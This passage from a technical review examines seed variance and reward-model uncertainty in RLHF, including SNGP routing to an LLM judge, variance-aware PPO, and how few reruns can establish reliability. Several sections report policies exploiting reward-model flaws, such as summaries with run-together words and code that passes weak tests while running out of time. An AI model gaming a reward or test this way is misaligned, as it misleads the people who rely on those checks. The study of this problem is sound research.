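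Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, applied SNGP to a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. The model reads two answers together and predicts the difference in their quality, which avoids the free constant $C(x)$ in single scores. If $\phi$ is the transformed hidden state for a pair, its uncertainty is

$$u=\sqrt{1+c\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}.$$

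The matrix $\Sigma$ is small in directions that the training pairs cover well, and $c$ sets the scale. The model divides its predicted quality difference by $u$, so it makes weaker predictions about unfamiliar pairs.

After training on 6,766 preference pairs, the model was more uncertain on two outside benchmarks than on its own data, and its more uncertain predictions were more often wrong. The researchers sent the most uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons before it answers, and compared the results with those from sending the same number of random pairs. The table gives accuracy in percent when DeepSeek-R1 judged 42.5% of RewardBench pairs or 44.1% of RM-Bench pairs.

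| Test | Reward model alone | Random pairs to judge | Uncertain pairs to judge | Judge alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.3 | 89.1 | 91.6 | 92.3 |
| RM-Bench, all pairs | 68.0 | 77.1 | 81.9 | 88.1 |
| RM-Bench, hard pairs | 44.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 78.9 |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty closed 86% of the gap between the reward model and the judge on RewardBench, but only 60% on the hard RM-Bench pairs, which test whether a model can ignore style and notice differences in content. The reward model did worse than chance on those hard pairs, and its uncertainty was low on many of its mistakes. A method based on distance is unlikely to detect a bias that the reward model learned from its training data, because the bias also affects familiar answers.

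Xu and colleagues also used this routing in RLHF. The policy's win rate on Arena-Hard was 28.1% with the reward model alone, 28.5% when the judge received about 17.5% of pairs at random, and 29.8% when it received the most uncertain 18.3%. These differences are small enough that variation between training runs could explain them. Xu and colleagues also didn't test whether SNGP detects errors that reward models from several seeds share.

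SNGP takes little more compute to run than an ordinary network. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), it matches ensembles at detecting unfamiliar inputs but doesn't capture the uncertainty between different solutions that fit the training data. These include the solutions that different seeds reach, so SNGP can't replace a comparison between seeds.

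Distance from the training data may also be a poor predictor of where a policy will exploit a reward model. In Sahoo and colleagues' three-run experiment, the policy with the most measured hacking damage and ensemble disagreement started from answers closest to the center of the reward model's training data. This evidence is weak, and distance from the center is a cruder measure than the one SNGP uses.

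## What happens when RLHF is run again

A developer who has trained one good policy with RLHF may want to know whether running the pipeline again would produce another. Repeating only the last stage takes far less compute than repeating every stage, but it leaves most of the random choices unchanged.

### Three kinds of rerun

The table lists what changes when a developer keeps the data and settings and repeats more or less of the pipeline.

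| What the developer repeats | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Policy training | Order of prompts, sampled answers | The reward model and all its errors |
| Reward model and policy, from one base model | Also the scoring head's initial weights and the order of comparisons | Errors inherited from the base model |
| Everything, including pretraining | Also the base model's initial weights and its sample or order of text | Errors that reward models from every seed share |

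Let $Q_{ijk}$ be the average quality of the policy from pretraining run $i$, reward model $j$ and policy run $k$. We can write it as

$$Q_{ijk} = m + P_i + F_{ij} + S_{ijk},$$

where $m$ is the average over all possible reruns and the other three terms average zero. If their variances are $\sigma_P^2$, $\sigma_F^2$ and $\sigma_S^2$, repeating only policy training exposes $\sigma_S^2$. Retraining the reward model as well exposes $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_S^2$, and only a full rerun exposes all three. An error that every reward model makes lowers $m$, so it never appears as a difference between runs.

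A developer who keeps one base model has the same $P_i$ in every rerun. $P_i$ changes only with the next model generation, when the pretraining data and architecture have usually changed too, so the developer can't tell how much of the difference came from the pretraining seed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared refusal patterns in 150 models trained on preferences without a separate reward model. The patterns correlated at 0.98 when only the post-training seed differed and at 0.81 when the pretraining seed differed.

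Two reward models can disagree about many answers and still produce equally good policies, because errors that vary from prompt to prompt partly cancel when averaged. Errors that recur across prompts make the policies differ more. For example, only three of the five policies trained by Eisenstein and colleagues came to rely on lists.

### Eighty policies trained against one ensemble

In July 2025, Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a cautious version of PPO gives more consistent results. Ordinary PPO charges the policy the same price for moving toward any answer. Their version multiplies the price by the variance $\sigma^2(x,y)$ of an ensemble's scores for that answer:

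$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\left[\hat r(x,y) - \beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}\right].$$

Here $\hat r$ is the ensemble's mean score and $\beta$ sets the overall price. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities required to sum to one, gives

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \pi_0(y|x)\exp\left(\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\mu(x)}{\beta\,\sigma^2(x,y)} - 1\right),$$

where $\mu(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The paper's formula leaves out $\mu(x)$, which matters when the variances differ. Suppose two answers have equal scores but variances of 1 and 4, with $\beta=1$. Under the printed formula, adding 10 to both scores would multiply the odds of the low-variance answer by about 1,800. In the correct solution $\mu$ also rises by 10 and nothing changes.

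The paper illustrates the idea with three possible answers. The worst one has the most uncertain score, so it sometimes appears to be the best. The starting policy chooses each answer a third of the time. When the researchers optimized against randomly drawn scores, the ordinary method had a 39% chance of ending with a lower true reward than the starting policy, compared with 0.15% for the variance-aware method. The 0.15% figure can't be a simple count from the 1,000 draws the paper describes, because it would equal 1.5 draws.

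The researchers also prove that, under their assumptions, the variance-aware method is never more likely than the ordinary one to end below the starting policy. Their proof allows the policy's probabilities to sum to something other than one, but the result still holds for small steps from the starting policy when the probabilities must sum to one.

The benefit of the variance-aware method depends on how much the variance of the reward scores differs between answers. In a simulation from *Towards Reliable Alignment* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2024), when score variances ranged from 3 to 100, the standard deviation of the true reward across runs was 0.13 with the ordinary method and 0.04 with the variance-aware one. When they ranged only from 70 to 100, the figures were 0.14 and 0.12. If every answer had the same variance, the variance-aware method would be ordinary PPO with a different KL penalty.

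For the main experiment, Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 policies with each method in seven settings. They trained GPT-2 against their ten-headed Gemma ensemble and took its "true" score from a separate 8-billion-parameter reward model. They trained Mistral 7B and a small Qwen model on scores from prompted language models, which rated each text's aesthetic value from 1 to 100. Each table cell gives the ordinary result first.

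| Policy and source of reward | Mean true score | Standard deviation between runs | Runs below the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ensemble | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.28 / 0.11 | 29% / 5% |
| Mistral, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29.21 / 29.25 | 0.36 / 0.20 | 48% / 41% |
| Mistral, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.09 / 33.06 | 0.42 / 0.14 | 36% / 7% |
| Mistral, DeepSeek-V3 | 45.97 / 45.98 | 0.24 / 0.14 | 18% / 6% |
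| Qwen, Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.37 / 28.36 | 0.22 / 0.14 | 29% / 24% |
| Qwen, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32.12 / 32.13 | 0.30 / 0.14 | 39% / 16% |
| Qwen, DeepSeek-V3 | 46.01 / 46.00 | 0.22 / 0.14 | 29% / 24% |

The means are almost identical, so the variance-aware method made the results more consistent without making them better on average. The paper reports a significantly lower risk in all seven settings. Four of the differences are clear, but the reported p-values for the three smallest don't follow from 80 runs per method. A standard test gives p = 0.19 for 48% versus 41%, and p = 0.24 for each of the two settings with 29% versus 24%.

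Training did little to improve scores in any setting. For GPT-2, if run averages are roughly normally distributed, both risk figures imply a starting score near 0.16. Ordinary PPO therefore raised the score by about 0.15 on average, while the standard deviation between runs was 0.28. In the other six settings, the same calculation gives a gain of at most about 0.2 points on a 100-point scale. The paper lists a learning rate of about $3\times10^{-9}$ for Qwen, and if that is correct, training barely changed Qwen's weights.

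### Why the 80 runs do not measure reward-model seeds

All of the GPT-2 runs used the mean score of the same ten heads, without retraining them, so the experiment repeats only policy training. The 29% is the risk that another policy trained against this ensemble ends below the starting policy. It doesn't include the risk from training a new reward model.

Some of the spread may come from the evaluation. Each policy wrote one answer per prompt, sampled at a high temperature, which makes the choice of words more random. The prompts seem to be the 358 in RewardBench's chat category, since both sets come from the same sources. If the true scores of individual answers had a standard deviation of 2, the average of 358 scores would have a standard deviation of 0.11 from sampling alone. That is as large as the spread among the variance-aware GPT-2 policies.

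The prompted settings don't reproduce a reward model's seed-specific error either. The language model gave each answer a range of scores, and the score used in training was drawn at random from that range. The policy couldn't learn to exploit this noise as it would a persistent error, because the same answer could get a different score on a new draw.

The theory also assumes that a reward model's errors on different answers are independent. The ten heads can't satisfy this because they share one network and so make similar errors on similar answers. Their score variances on RewardBench imply a correlation of 0.72 to 0.99, depending on the category, between a head's errors on two answers to the same prompt. Part of this correlation comes from the harmless constant $C(x)$, but the method's variance penalty counts the constant too.

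Assuming that a reward model's errors on different prompts are independent can greatly understate the risk of a bad policy. Suppose a policy starts every answer with a greeting, and the reward model's error on each greeting has a standard deviation of 1. If the errors are independent, their average over 1,000 prompts has a standard deviation of 0.03. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.71. A reward model that overrates a greeting on one prompt probably overrates it on others, so the correlated case is the realistic one.

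### Repeating the reward model and the policy

Huang and colleagues repeated more of the pipeline, running every stage after pretraining with four seeds. At each of three model sizes, all runs started from the same published Pythia base model, so $P_i$ stayed fixed. The next table gives reward-model accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Size | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
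|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 62.8 ± 0.2 | 62.7 ± 1.3 |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9 ± 0.3 | 66.5 ± 1.0 |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9 ± 0.4 | 68.6 ± 0.3 |

The reward models had trained only on Reddit summaries. At the two smaller sizes, the seed mattered more on news than on Reddit, even though average accuracy was nearly the same on both.

The policies differed much more. Two 1-billion-parameter runs reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85, far above 3.17, the upper bound for choosing the best of 64 answers. The KL penalty subtracted roughly 2.5 and 4.3 points from their rewards, yet both still ended with higher total reward than the other runs. Their summaries ran words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". GPT-3.5 preferred them to human-written summaries less than 20% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy.

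Reward-model accuracy did not predict these failures, since it varied by only 0.2 points across the four seeds at that size. The small reward models also performed poorly in general, agreeing with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of comparisons, while the two larger sizes agreed on 73% and 77%. All the small reward models may have shared a weakness that made the failures possible, with the seed determining which policies exploited it.

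Training several new policies against the same two reward models would help show whether the reward model or the policy's sampling caused the two failures. If nearly all the new policies ran words together, the reward model would be the likely cause.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found smaller differences when it used a reward model to train a policy on math and chat prompts, then repeated the training with a second seed. The two policies differed by at most 2.1 points on every benchmark except GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, where they differed by 4.0. The repeat appears to cover only policy training, and two runs give only a very rough idea of the spread.

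In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, reward models trained from different seeds agreed less as RLHF moved the policy further from its starting point, so reruns that retrain the reward model should diverge more under a weaker KL penalty. Huang and colleagues used one penalty throughout, so they didn't test this.

### When the reward is fixed

In many coding and math tasks, a program can check the answer, so developers don't need to train a reward model. Every rerun then uses the same reward, and results vary only because of randomness in policy training.

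Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, rewarded policies for writing programs that passed tests. Across three seeds, their 32-billion-parameter policies solved an average of 61.6% of problems on a coding benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter policies.

Other policies in the study trained on a looser reward that used only tests with small inputs, so a slow program could pass. At 32 billion parameters, they solved 61.7 ± 0.5% of problems, almost the same share as policies trained on all the tests. But on hard problems, 17.3 ± 1.3% of their programs ran out of time or memory, compared with 8.7 ± 0.9% when the reward used all the tests. The difference appeared across all three seeds. A shared error in RLHF would behave the same way. Every rerun would exploit the same flaw, and the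 close agreement between runs would make the result look reliable.

There was also some variation between seeds that the number of solved problems did not show. Among policies trained on all the tests, the share of hard problems with wrong answers or crashes was 49.0 ± 3.3%. This spread is wider partly because the measure covers only the hard problems, which are fewer.

Two other studies that reward correct answers report moderate spreads. *SD-Search* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions using a search tool. Over five seeds, the model averaged 42.8% exact matches, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. *PRIOR* (2026) trained a model that uses tools to answer questions about images, starting from two supervised fine-tunings. Over three seeds each, the standard deviations were 0.2 and 1.1 points. On a single benchmark of scientific charts, one starting point gave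 a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

Behavior that the reward doesn't measure can vary far more. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to decide whether an assistant should speak up in a group conversation. The reward depended only on whether the decision was correct. They tested whether the model's written reasoning influenced its decisions by cutting the reasoning in half or replacing it with neutral filler. Their measure is how much more often filler changed the decision than cutting did, so a positive value suggests the content of the reasoning mattered.

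The measure was +0.126 before training. After training with three different seeds, it was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant in tests across individual conversations. A researcher with only one run could therefore have reported, with apparent confidence, either that training preserved the reasoning's influence or that training reversed it.

Such a test holds the trained model fixed, so it measures how much the result would change with other conversations, but not with another training run. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compared the two kinds of variation in supervised fine-tuning and found that changing only the training seed produced a spread about twice as large as the usual error bar.

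### How much current training still uses reward models

Exact checks have replaced learned reward models in part of post-training. Zheng and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with checkable rewards as a standard method for code reasoning. This kind of training avoids seed-specific reward-model errors, but a flaw in the tests can still affect every run.

Open-ended answers are harder to check. On open-ended benchmarks in *Where and What to Reward?*, policies trained on math and chat with a reward model scored well above policies trained only with exact checks. Scores on a chat benchmark also rose with the share of open-ended prompts in training. Learned reward models are therefore still useful in 2026 research, particularly where nobody can write an exact test.

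Research papers don't establish how much the leading commercial models depend on learned reward models. Banerjee and colleagues call RLHF a key part of training ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3, but the documents they cite for those systems date from 2023 and 2024. Laboratories also use language model judges with written criteria, and their mix of methods may have changed considerably since those documents were published.

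Some developers use DPO to avoid training a separate reward model, but DPO still learns a reward implicitly, because the change in an answer's log-probability acts as its score. Huang and colleagues found that this implicit score predicted people's choices less accurately than an ordinary reward model did, at all three model sizes and with all four seeds. Removing the separate model therefore doesn't remove errors in learning from preferences.

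### How much a few reruns can establish

Suppose each independent run fails with probability $p$. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure probability that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Runs without a failure | Failure probability could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
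| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Five successful runs are consistent with a pipeline that fails almost half the time. The spread is also hard to measure with few runs. If results are normally distributed, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about half to six times the value calculated from three runs, or about 0.6 to 3.7 times the value calculated from four.

These calculations treat the runs as independent, but runs that share a base model may succeed or fail together. Suppose RLHF always fails on one base model in five and never fails on the others. A developer with one base model then has an 80% chance of seeing 80 successes in 80 runs. RLHF still has a 20% chance of failing on the next base model, far above the 3.7% in the table. The 80 runs provide only one observation for estimating risk across base models. The same problem arises when all runs share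 a reward model, as the 80 GPT-2 policies did.

The dependence will usually be weaker than this. If failures in two runs with the same base model have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for the effective number of reward models also applies to runs. Eighty runs then estimate the average failure rate about as precisely as nine independent ones:

$$\frac{80}{1+79\times0.1}\approx 9.$$

A developer can separate the sources of variation by repeating each stage several times, for example by training three reward models from one base model and three policies against each reward model. The variance among policies that share a reward model estimates $\sigma_S^2$. The variance of the three group averages estimates $\sigma_F^2+\sigma_S^2/3$, so subtracting a third of the first estimate gives an estimate of $\sigma_F^2$. That estimate would be rough with only three reward models, and measuring $\sigma_P^2$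 would require repeating the whole experiment on several separately pretrained base models.
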